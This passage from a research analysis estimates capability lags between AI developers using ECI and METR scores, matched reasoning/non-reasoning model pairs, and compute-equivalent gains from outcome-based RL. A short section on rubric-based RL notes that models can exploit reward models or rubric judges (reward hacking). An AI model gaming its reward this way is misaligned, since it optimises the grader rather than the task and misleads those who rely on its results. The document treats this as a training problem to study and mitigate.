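Another error at the top of the benchmark makes lags look longer, so saturation doesn't always favour the trailing developer. METR has to estimate how long its tasks take people, and the longest estimates in any noisy set are likely to be too high. Only the strongest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks, so the error raises the leader's horizon more than the follower's. Using one method, METR estimates that correcting the error would lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut applied only to the leader would shorten the lag by 2.2 months (own calculation).

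### Refitting moves old gaps

Each refit of a stitched index can change the gaps between old models. In October 2025, o3 was 5.8 ECI points behind GPT-5. By September 2026, it was 2.9 points behind, though neither model had changed:

| Data | o3 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, each setting scored separately | 144.2 (high effort) | 150 (medium effort) | 5.8 |
| December 2025, one score per model | 146.8 | 150 | 3.2 |
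| September 2026, one score per model | 147.1 | 150 | 2.9 |

At 14.2 points a year, the gap fell from 4.9 months to 2.5 (own calculation). OpenAI had released the two models 3.7 months apart.

Between October and December, Epoch AI stopped scoring each reasoning setting separately and began giving each model one score, based on its best setting. It also added new benchmark results. About nine tenths of the narrowing had already appeared in the December data, which Epoch AI published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The remaining 0.3 points came later, under the same scoring rule, so they must come from new data and refitting.

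The October data allow a rough estimate of the new rule's effect. GPT-5 scored slightly lower at high effort, the setting the December table uses, than at medium effort. Its high-effort score was 148.5 in one October table and 149.6 in another. Fixing that score at 150 and stretching the scale to match leaves o3 either 4.7 or 5.5 points behind, depending on the table. The change of setting would then explain between 0.3 and 1.2 of the 2.9 points (own calculations).

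Models with only one scored setting in October provide another check, because choosing the best setting could not have helped them. By December, Grok 4 had gained 1.5 points, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had gained 2.0, and o3 had gained 2.5, while the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had barely moved (own calculations). New data probably explains more of the change than the new rule does, but the two happened together, and the published scores don't fully separate their effects.

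Refits can change an open model's lag by even more. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in October, which put it 10.0 months behind by the look-back rule. Its score in the September 2026 table is 140.6, which puts it 6.8 months behind on the same day (own calculations).

They can also invalidate the comparisons that people use to explain a gap. Epoch AI compared a seven-point gap to the step from o3 to GPT-5, but on the September 2026 scale, seven points is closer to the step from o1 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released 7.7 months apart (own calculation). Reports of a score gap should therefore give the date of the data and use scores from the same edition of the index.

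### A separate set of tests for each era

In the SemiAnalysis report *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject a single continuous scale. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. People design it to separate the models of the time, developers raise their scores until it saturates, and everyone moves on to other benchmarks. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and use a different set of tests for each. For early scaling, they compare Llama 2-70B with GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro.

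They conclude that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of an era, and the others work out how it did so and catch up. In each era, open models took half as long as in the previous era to match the first closed model.

The method has three advantages. Tests chosen for an era are less likely to be far too easy or far too hard for that era's models. SemiAnalysis also ran most of the tests itself, using the software and settings that people would have used when each model came out. Finally, catch-up times are all in months, so they can be compared across eras even though scores can't.

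The cycles are weaker evidence than the catch-up times. As the six-month example showed, raw scores on any set of tests will diverge and then converge as the models pass through its range, even if the lag stays constant. Catch-up times don't have this problem, but they depend on which model counts as the first of its era, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models is subjective.

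The September 2026 ECI scores show how much that choice can matter. The starting models below are plausible candidates picked for this test, not SemiAnalysis's own list (own calculations, dating Kimi K3 from its weights):

| Era | First closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1-405B | 16.3 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
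| Reasoning | o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Agentic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3.1 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.1 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 4.4 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.7 |

Starting the later eras with o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives 16.3, 7.2 and 4.4 months, which is close to halving each time. Starting them with o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.6 gives 16.3, 4.3 and 5.7 months, and the halving disappears. This doesn't refute SemiAnalysis's result, because the ECI isn't built to measure agentic work. But three eras provide only two ratios, and a different starting model can change either of them.

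The boundaries between eras are also clearer on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found both a jump and a faster trend when reasoning models arrived, but an index made from WeirdML results showed no acceleration. Separate test sets work well for comparing models released within about a year of each other, but less well for forecasting, which needs a trend across eras.

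### Checks to run on a lag

CAISI's nine scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are enough to try out the main checks. For each test, the difference between the two values of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divided by the slope, gives the gap in capability. The figures below use a slope of 0.1, weight the tests equally and convert at 14 points a year. They then add the 2.6 months between the two releases, treating Opus 4.6 as the frontier on its release day (own calculations):

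| Tests used | Months behind |
|---|---|
| All nine | 3.1 |
| The five on which both models scored below 90% | 6.2 |
| The two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 8.3 |

Leaving out the saturated tests doubles the lag. The largest part of the difference comes from the mock AIME, where DeepSeek scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. Those five percentage points convert to 8.9 months in DeepSeek's favour, enough to cancel about half of its combined deficit on the five unsaturated tests. A sensible rule is to fix a range in advance and drop any test on which either model scores outside it. Epoch AI does something similar for its domain scores, which require results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field.

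The next check is to drop one benchmark at a time and recompute the lag. With the five unsaturated tests, the lag ranges from 5.6 months without ARC-AGI-2 to 7.3 without FrontierScience. A small group of tasks can have a larger effect. When METR removed the public tasks from its suite, about 15% of the total, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. At a 131-day doubling time, that drop equals 3.2 months of progress (own calculation). Almost all of it came from five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

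Training to the test could explain why *how far behind are open models* found a longer lag on private benchmarks, and comparing private tests with public ones helps to detect it. The 8.3 months in the table fits that pattern, but it comes from only two tests, which also differ from the others in subject. The comparison is more convincing when the private and public questions test the same skill at the same difficulty.

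Finally, a lag estimate should come with an interval. If the five unsaturated tests were a random sample of all the tests someone might have used, the 90% interval around 6.2 months would run from 3.5 to 8.9. Even that is too narrow, because it leaves out uncertainty in the slope and the frontier's pace. With a slope of 0.2, the central estimate would be 4.4 months (own calculations). The pace is uncertain because Epoch AI found that several growth curves fit the history of each measure about equally well. Epoch AI's widely repeated October 2025 estimate of a three-month lag was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3.

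## Comparing models with and without reasoning training

The closest available estimate of the effect of giving up outcome-based RL is the gap between a model and its reasoning-trained counterpart. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented pair, are 6.6 ECI points apart, or about 5.6 months at the frontier's recent pace. This probably underestimates the delay for a developer that gave up the method completely, because DeepSeek also used outcome-based RL to make V3.

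### Three versions of the commitment

The loss depends on what the developer promises. A strict commitment rules out outcome-based RL anywhere in the model's history, including in any model whose text it learns to imitate. A teacher-allowed commitment covers only the developer's own training, so the developer can still fine-tune on solutions written by someone else's reasoning model. A preference-allowed commitment rules out RL only on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tests, so the developer can still use RL to fit its models to people's preferences.

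The strict version is hard to follow because web pages can contain text written by models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, the starting point for both V3 and R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A developer that collected web text in 2026 would also pick up the output of reasoning models, unless it filtered that out or used only older pages. V3-Base is still one of the best-documented models that come close to the strict version, but it has had no fine-tuning, so it isn't a usable assistant. GPT-4 may also qualify, though OpenAI has published little about its training.

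A model labeled "non-reasoning" may still have been trained with reinforcement learning (RL). For simplicity, Epoch AI applies the label to every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with seven exceptions. DeepSeek-V3 counts as non-reasoning under this rule, even though its training included RL.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are close to the teacher-allowed version. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning ordinary models on R1's outputs, using about 800,000 examples for the Qwen-based ones, and did not run RL on them. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models are a borderline case. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage in which the small model writes its own answers and is trained to bring its word probabilities closer to those of a larger, RL-trained teacher. The small model learns from its own attempts, as in RL, but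 nothing checks whether those attempts succeeded.

The preference-allowed version resembles the standard training method before reasoning models, which was supervised fine-tuning followed by RL from human preferences. Chat models released before September 2024, such as the first GPT-4o, were probably trained in roughly this way, but their developers have not published enough to confirm it.

### Matched pairs

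These are six plausible pairs from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, with the gaps converted at 14.2 points a year (own calculations):

| Without reasoning training, or with less | Reasoning model | Gap (ECI points) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (144.8) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2 (140.6) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 5.5 | 4.7 |
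| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (129.4) | o1 (142.7) | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (143.6) | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | 15.1 | 12.8 |

The first four pairs give between 4.7 and 6.3 months, and the two OpenAI pairs give about twice that. One possible reason is that GPT-4o had less outcome-based RL than V3 or Qwen3 Instruct, which would make it a better stand-in for a model from a developer that gave up the method. The scores aren't enough to tell whether this is the reason, because o1 may also have benefited from other improvements, and GPT-5.5 Instant may be a smaller model than GPT-5.5.

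The shorter figures also have wide margins of error. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the 90% interval is 2.6 to 9.5 months for V3 and R1, and 2.4 to 8.7 months for the Qwen3 pair (own calculations).

The measured gap also depends on which versions are compared. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, and the new version scores 137.1. It is 2.2 months behind the original R1 but 4.1 months behind the R1 update that followed in May (own calculations).

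### What spoils the pairs

DeepSeek-V3's training breaks all three versions of the commitment. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to generate solutions in mathematics, programming and logic. For each field, DeepSeek trained a specialist model with fine-tuning and RL, had it write many solutions, and kept the good ones as training examples for V3. DeepSeek then ran RL on V3 itself, using rules to check the final answers to some mathematics problems and a compiler to run V3's programs against test cases.

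DeepSeek measured the effect of the R1-type examples by adding them to the training of an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. This raised the model's score from 74.6% to 83.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. On the logistic scale that underlies the ECI, these gains equal 38% and 23% of the remaining difference between V3 and R1 on the same tests. If V3 benefited as much as V2.5 did, a V3 without those examples would be 6.9 to 7.7 months behind R1 instead of 5.6 (own calculations). This correction excludes the effect of V3's own RL, which DeepSeek did not report separately.

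Some of the difference between V3 and R1 comes from the extra fine-tuning and preference training that DeepSeek gave R1, rather than from outcome-based RL. A developer whose commitment allows preference training could still do both, so comparing the two models may overstate what that developer would lose by giving up outcome-based RL.

R1-Zero is a cleaner experiment because DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning and trained V3-Base with 10,400 steps of RL alone. In each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. The 62-point rise overstates how much a developer would lose under a strict commitment, because the developer would still fine-tune its base model on good demonstrations.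 Its model would probably score between V3-Base's 15.6% and V3's 39.2%. R1-Zero and V3-Base don't have ECI scores, so the gap between them can't be converted to months in the same way.

In the Qwen3 pair, the July Instruct model very probably had outcome-based RL, but it is unclear how much. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, lists both models at 235 billion parameters. The Instruct model has only a non-thinking mode, while the Thinking model has only a thinking mode and is meant to think at greater length than before. Qwen describes the training of both only as "Pretraining & Post-training". But *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which the team published the same month, reports using a new RL method on "the latest Qwen3 models". The April 2025 version of Qwen3-235B certainly had RL. Alibaba added its non-thinking mode after RL on checked problems, then ran another round of RL on more than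 20 kinds of task.

That would shrink the gap, because RL can teach a model to think at length even in a mode meant for short answers. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that RL in non-thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score in that mode from 17% to 43% and lengthened its average answer from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode, so the training closed 46% of the original difference between the two modes (own calculation).

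The Kimi pair has a different flaw. Moonshot released K2 Thinking almost four months after K2, so some of the difference between them may come from improvements unrelated to reasoning.

Most of the "without" models had some outcome-based RL or learned from models that did, so five or six months is more likely too short than too long for a strict commitment. The OpenAI pairs suggest the true figure could be about a year, but much less is known about how OpenAI trained them.

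### Epoch AI's estimate in training compute

Another measure of the benefit of reasoning training is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated this gain for several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for each amount of compute. They then found the point where the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided the compute at that point by the compute of the non-reasoning model:

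compute-equivalent gain = compute the curve requires for the reasoning model's score / compute of the non-reasoning model

Suppose an ordinary model scores 50% on a test and, on the fitted curve, ten times as much compute would raise the score to 73% and a hundred times as much to 88%. The gain from reasoning training is then 10x if the reasoning version scores 73% and 100x if it scores 88%. A difference of 15 percentage points changes the estimated gain tenfold, which is one reason such estimates vary so much.

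On GPQA Diamond, o1 gained about 9x over GPT-4o. Across GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 (difficult school competition problems) and the mock AIME, most estimates for the OpenAI and Claude pairs fell between 1x and 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Epoch AI considers this plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, at least on these tests. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so a developer that gave up reasoning training would save little compute.

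A tenfold gain isn't yet a lag, because its length in months depends on how fast other developers add compute and improve their methods.

Epoch AI acknowledged weaknesses in the estimate. The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than reasoning training. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too few models for a good curve, and Gemini had no compute estimates. Some models may also have seen the test questions in training.

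Newer models in a family usually have better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. It therefore overstates the effect of compute and understates how much more would be needed to match a reasoning model, which would make the true gain larger than 10x. Epoch AI concluded that the figures are highly uncertain but still fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

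### Training and thinking time

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before they answer. Users can turn off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allows the effect of this extra writing to be separated from that of reasoning training. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on and off, and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a 10x total gain would be about 3.2x from each.

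The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025 show a similar split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 133.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 with thinking off and 139.1 with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. About 47% of the 5.5-point rise was present with thinking off, and the other 53% came from turning it on. Thinking also added 2.1 points to Claude Opus 4.1's score and 4.4 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's (own calculations).

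The even split depends on treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as if it didn't think any longer than its predecessor. In fact its answers were two to three times as long. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrected for this in October 2025. Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and read off what it would have scored with answers as short as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The difference between that figure and the older model's actual score is the benefit of training at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers:

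| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92% figure is the least reliable, because Ord's straight line fits poorly where scores are close to zero. When Ord tried S-shaped curves, longer answers still accounted for most of the gain. But the whole analysis uses only one pair of models.

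Giving up reasoning training would sacrifice more than the small gains at equal output length. A developer can let any model write for longer, but a model without reasoning training benefits much less from it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. It adds that more RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, including many of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

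The lag of a developer without outcome-based RL should therefore include most of the benefit of longer thinking, except what the developer can get by other means. It could take a vote among many answers, a method that raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% and that also works for models without RL. It could also train its model to imitate the long reasoning of other models, though a strict commitment to avoid outcome-based RL would limit it to reasoning written by people or by models trained without outcome-based RL.

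### Large gains in mathematics, small ones elsewhere

The gain from reasoning training varies greatly between kinds of task. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba tested V3, R1 and the April 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, whose thinking mode users could turn on and off:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking off | Qwen3, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 28.8 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 81.5 |
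| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 33.1 | 64.3 | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 62.9 | 71.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 89.1 | 92.9 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 80.4 | 84.6 |
| BFCL v3 (using software tools) | 57.6 | 56.9 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 |

Scores improved greatly in mathematics and competition programming and moderately in science, while instruction-following scores hardly changed or fell slightly. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference between V3 and R1 on the AIME would equal about 15 months of frontier progress, and the difference on GPQA Diamond would equal a little under five months (own calculations).

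Thinking at answer time accounts for some of this, and so do the other stages of R1's training. DeepSeek published scores for R1 at several points in training, so we can look separately at a stage of RL on reasoning tasks. During that stage, the AIME 2024 score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of open-ended requests, in which an AI judge compares answers, AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The big gains on these two tests came in R1's final stage, which raised AlpacaEval to 87.6 and ArenaHard to 92.3. That stage combined checked tasks with rewards from preference models, so the two effects are hard to separate, but Guo and colleagues saw only marginal gains in mathematics and programming by then. A developer with a preference-allowed commitment could probably keep much of the improvement on open-ended requests.

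Alibaba reported a similar rise in mathematics. Qwen3-235B's AIME 2024 score went from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps of RL on problems with checked answers. In both cases the model had already learned from examples of long reasoning, and RL added another 15 points.

The August 2025 study from Epoch AI covers a wider range of tests. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on each benchmark in its collection. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. They showed little or no improvement on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI had likewise found minimal gains from o1-preview over GPT-4o in personal writing and editing.

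Most of the results fit the explanation that answers in mathematics are easy to check, so developers can reward them reliably. But reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on it, even though GPT-4.5 was known for good writing and probably had more training compute.

The gains also depend on where developers have chosen to apply RL. R1 scored only modestly higher than V3 on the software test SWE-Bench Verified (49.2% against 42.0%), even though software is easy to check with tests. Guo and colleagues say they did little RL on such tasks because evaluation was slow. Developers have since trained models extensively with RL for agentic work, as Moonshot and Zhipu AI report, so model pairs from early 2025 probably understate how much software engineering ability a developer would now lose by giving up RL.

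The "10%" also says little about ordinary work. Because benchmarks favour checkable tasks, tasks with no gain may be much more common outside them.

### Tasks that are hard to check

By 2026 developers had begun to extend RL to tasks without a single right answer. The main method is to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual calculation. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model judges whether the answer meets it. The reward is

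(weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / sum of all weights

For a reply to a customer's complaint, answering the question might have a weight of 3, a polite tone a weight of 1, and inventing a refund policy, which is a bad feature, a weight of 2. A reply that answers the question rudely but invents nothing earns (3 + 2) / 6, or 0.83. The same reply with an invented policy earns 0.5.

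The reward is only as good as the rubric and the judge. DeepSeek had the same problem with R1 and used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, because longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward model. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem, which is that open-ended requests lead to vague rubrics, but carelessly making the requests more specific can introduce invented references that no model can verify. Every answer then fails, and the model learns nothing. The paper's method rewrites requests and rubrics together and discards combinations that give no useful signal.

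*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which a mixture of checked problems and rubric-graded questions beat either alone. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes similar attempts for writing, including methods that compare two answers instead of grading each separately. Epoch AI reports that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL outside mathematics and coding.

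There is much less evidence that this has sped up progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found a faster trend after reasoning models arrived, but it came from three measures that focus heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The exception, WeirdML, did not show the faster trend even though it consists of programming tasks. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent RL may not have focused on.

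Rubrics matter most for a preference-allowed commitment, because whether the developer could use them would depend on how it was worded. A rubric for a mathematics problem could have one criterion, that the final answer matches the known one, and a language model could apply it without a program to check the answer. If the commitment allowed this, the developer would give up very little.

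## Projecting the lag from trends and from compute

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far a developer without outcome-based RL would trail the frontier, so the lags in this section are our own calculations from published scores and growth rates.

In the matched pairs, the model without reasoning training trails its counterpart by about five or six months, or about a year in OpenAI's case. Most of those pairs date from 2024 and 2025. A developer that gave up outcome-based RL just before the first reasoning models came out would now have gone more than two years without it, while its competitors kept getting better at using it.

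Extending the trend of non-reasoning models to 3 December 2026 puts that developer about 19 months behind the frontier. Converting the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training into time gives about 11 months with the usual growth figures, and 5 to 25 months with others. Much of the difference between the two estimates depends on whether reasoning training caused the faster progress of the last two years or only coincided with it.

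### Extending the non-reasoning trend

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the ECI scores it had on 1 September 2026. The reasoning line is the 13-model trend line used earlier for Kimi K3, and it rises 14.2 points a year. The non-reasoning line rises 6.4 points a year. It is fitted to ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, each the best non-reasoning model when it came out.

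The non-reasoning line stops in February 2025 because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, not because developers stopped releasing non-reasoning models. Epoch AI also counts seven earlier models as reasoning models: the three o1 models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On its last day the non-reasoning line stands at 135.55. Another 1.76 years at the same pace takes it to 3 December 2026:

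135.55 + 6.4 × 1.76 = 146.8

The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024 and rises 14.2 points a year, so it reaches 146.8 after (146.8 − 137.3) / 14.2 = 0.67 years, in mid-May 2025. That is 18.6 months before 3 December 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and came out on 16 April 2025. Measured from that release instead of the trend line, the lag is 19.6 months.

This lag grows by 0.55 months every month, because the reasoning line takes only 0.45 months to gain the 0.53 points that the non-reasoning line gains in a month. The developer would have been 12 months behind in December 2025 and would be 25 months behind in December 2027. The growth depends only on the ratio of the two slopes. The ECI suits this calculation because, according to Epoch AI's page explaining the scale, *Epoch Capabilities Index*, one slope can meaningfully be compared with another, although a slope means nothing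 by itself.

The projected lag has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI refitted each line to 500 resampled versions of the data, then added the typical scatter of models around the line, to get a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. For the non-reasoning line in February 2025, that range is 130.3 to 140.4, or about five points either way. The same margin in December 2026 would mean a lag of 14 to 23 months. Even this range is too narrow, because the projection extends the line by 21 months and the line is based on less than 24 months of data.

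### GPT-4.5 and the models that came after it

GPT-4.5 gives a second estimate that depends less on the line. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes it as a conventional model, trained without explicit RL for reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. The first model to reach that level was o1, which OpenAI had released 2.4 months earlier.

A developer that had GPT-4.5 in February 2025 would still be roughly 2.4 months behind if it then improved as fast as the frontier. If it never improved, it would now be 23.5 months behind, the time since o1 came out. The first case would mean that outcome-based RL contributed nothing to frontier progress after February 2025, and the second would mean that all the progress came from it. At the non-reasoning pace of 6.4 points a year, the developer would have reached 148.9 by now. GPT-5 was the first model to score that high,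 in August 2025, so the lag would be 15.9 months. This is shorter than 18.6 months mainly because GPT-4.5 scored two points above the trend line.

The 2.4-month estimate is sensitive to small changes in GPT-4.5's score. The score's interval runs from 134.9 to 139.4, and a score one point lower would have matched GPT-4.5 to o1-mini instead of o1. GPT-4.5 would then have been 5.5 months behind at release, and a developer that stopped there would be 26.7 months behind now.

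Developers have kept releasing models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, so the extended line can be compared with real scores:

| Model | Release | ECI | Extended line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 update | March 2025 | 137.1 | 136.0 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | 136.4 | +1.2 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 137.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | July 2025 | 139.0 | 138.1 | +0.9 |
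| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 | 143.1 | +0.4 |

The line predicts the five models' scores surprisingly well. They beat it by 1.3 points on average, which would shorten the lag by about a month. But the agreement may be partly luck, because the models differ from the imagined developer's in two ways that affect scores in opposite directions. The models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and very probably Alibaba's, benefited from outcome-based RL, so a developer that had given it up would score lower. But only Kimi K2, which beat the line by the most, was its maker's best model at the time. OpenAI, for example, sold far stronger models than GPT-5.5 Instant, and a developer that had only a non-reasoning model to offer would presumably have put more compute and care into it.

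### The scores from autumn 2026

The frontier has moved a long way since Epoch AI fitted the lines. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. On 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues gave the record as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, and noted that this was higher than the earlier reasoning trend would have predicted. The extended reasoning line stood at 168.0 that week, so the new record was six points, or about five months, ahead of it. The record was also at the top of the 90% range for the next record, which ended at 174.05.

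The record widens the score gap but hardly changes the lag, because the imagined developer's level is still 146.8 and the frontier passed it in spring 2025. Adding Claude Fable 5.2 to the 13 models and refitting the reasoning line steepens it to 15.6 points a year, but moves the date it reaches 146.8 by only three days. The estimate changes much only with the earlier division method, where a gap of 27 points divided by 14.2 points a year gives 23 months.

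Some of the rise may come from a change of method. The October scores predate the Bayesian version of the index that Barry described on 4 November, and the score of 174 came a week after his description. The sensitivity to perfect scores that Tim H pointed out is most likely to affect the strongest models, since they have the most perfect scores. Scores near 147 should be more reliable because they lie between the scale's two fixed points, 130 and 150.

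Anthropic saw signs of a further speed-up even before the autumn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rate of progress before and after several possible turning points. With the turning point at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, progress speeds up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With it at Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later, progress speeds up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. These estimates rest on very few models and vary greatly with the choice of turning point, and few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview accurately.

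Even a real speed-up at the frontier in 2026 would not immediately make the lag grow faster. The lag's growth depends on how fast the frontier was improving when it was at the trailing developer's current level, which for now means its pace in 2025. At 6.4 points a year, the developer would not reach the frontier's November 2025 level until early 2028, and its lag would start to grow faster only then.

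### From a compute gain to a number of months

The compute route doesn't need a trend in non-reasoning scores. It starts from the estimate in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that reasoning training was worth about ten times as much training compute. A developer without it performs like one with a tenth of the compute, so it is level with the frontier of the time when the frontier had a tenth of what it has now. The lag is the time that the frontier takes to grow tenfold:

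months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If the amount of computing grows 4x a year and better methods make each operation 3x as effective each year, effective compute grows 12x a year. At that rate, a 10x gain takes 12 months × ln 10 / ln 12, or 11.1 months.

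The lag depends on the logarithm of the gain, which reduces the effect of errors in the gain, but the gain is very uncertain. At 12x growth per year, a gain of 3x would mean a lag of 5 months, 30x would mean 16 and 100x would mean 22. Most estimates of the gain are between 1x and 100x, so this uncertainty alone could put the lag anywhere from zero to almost two years.

The growth rate has two parts, and neither is well known. On the hardware side, Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, gives the annual growth in compute spending as 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. These figures cover everything the companies use chips for, including experiments and serving customers, so the compute used to train a single model may grow at a different rate. According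 to an essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The same essay collects estimates of software progress, meaning how much less compute each year's methods need to reach the same capability. The best-known estimate, from 2024, is 3x a year for pretraining. Ho and colleagues, using their capability scale, found faster progress than earlier work had, and the essay lists their main result as 6x a year. The essay's author guesses 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, but says this guess might change from day to day.

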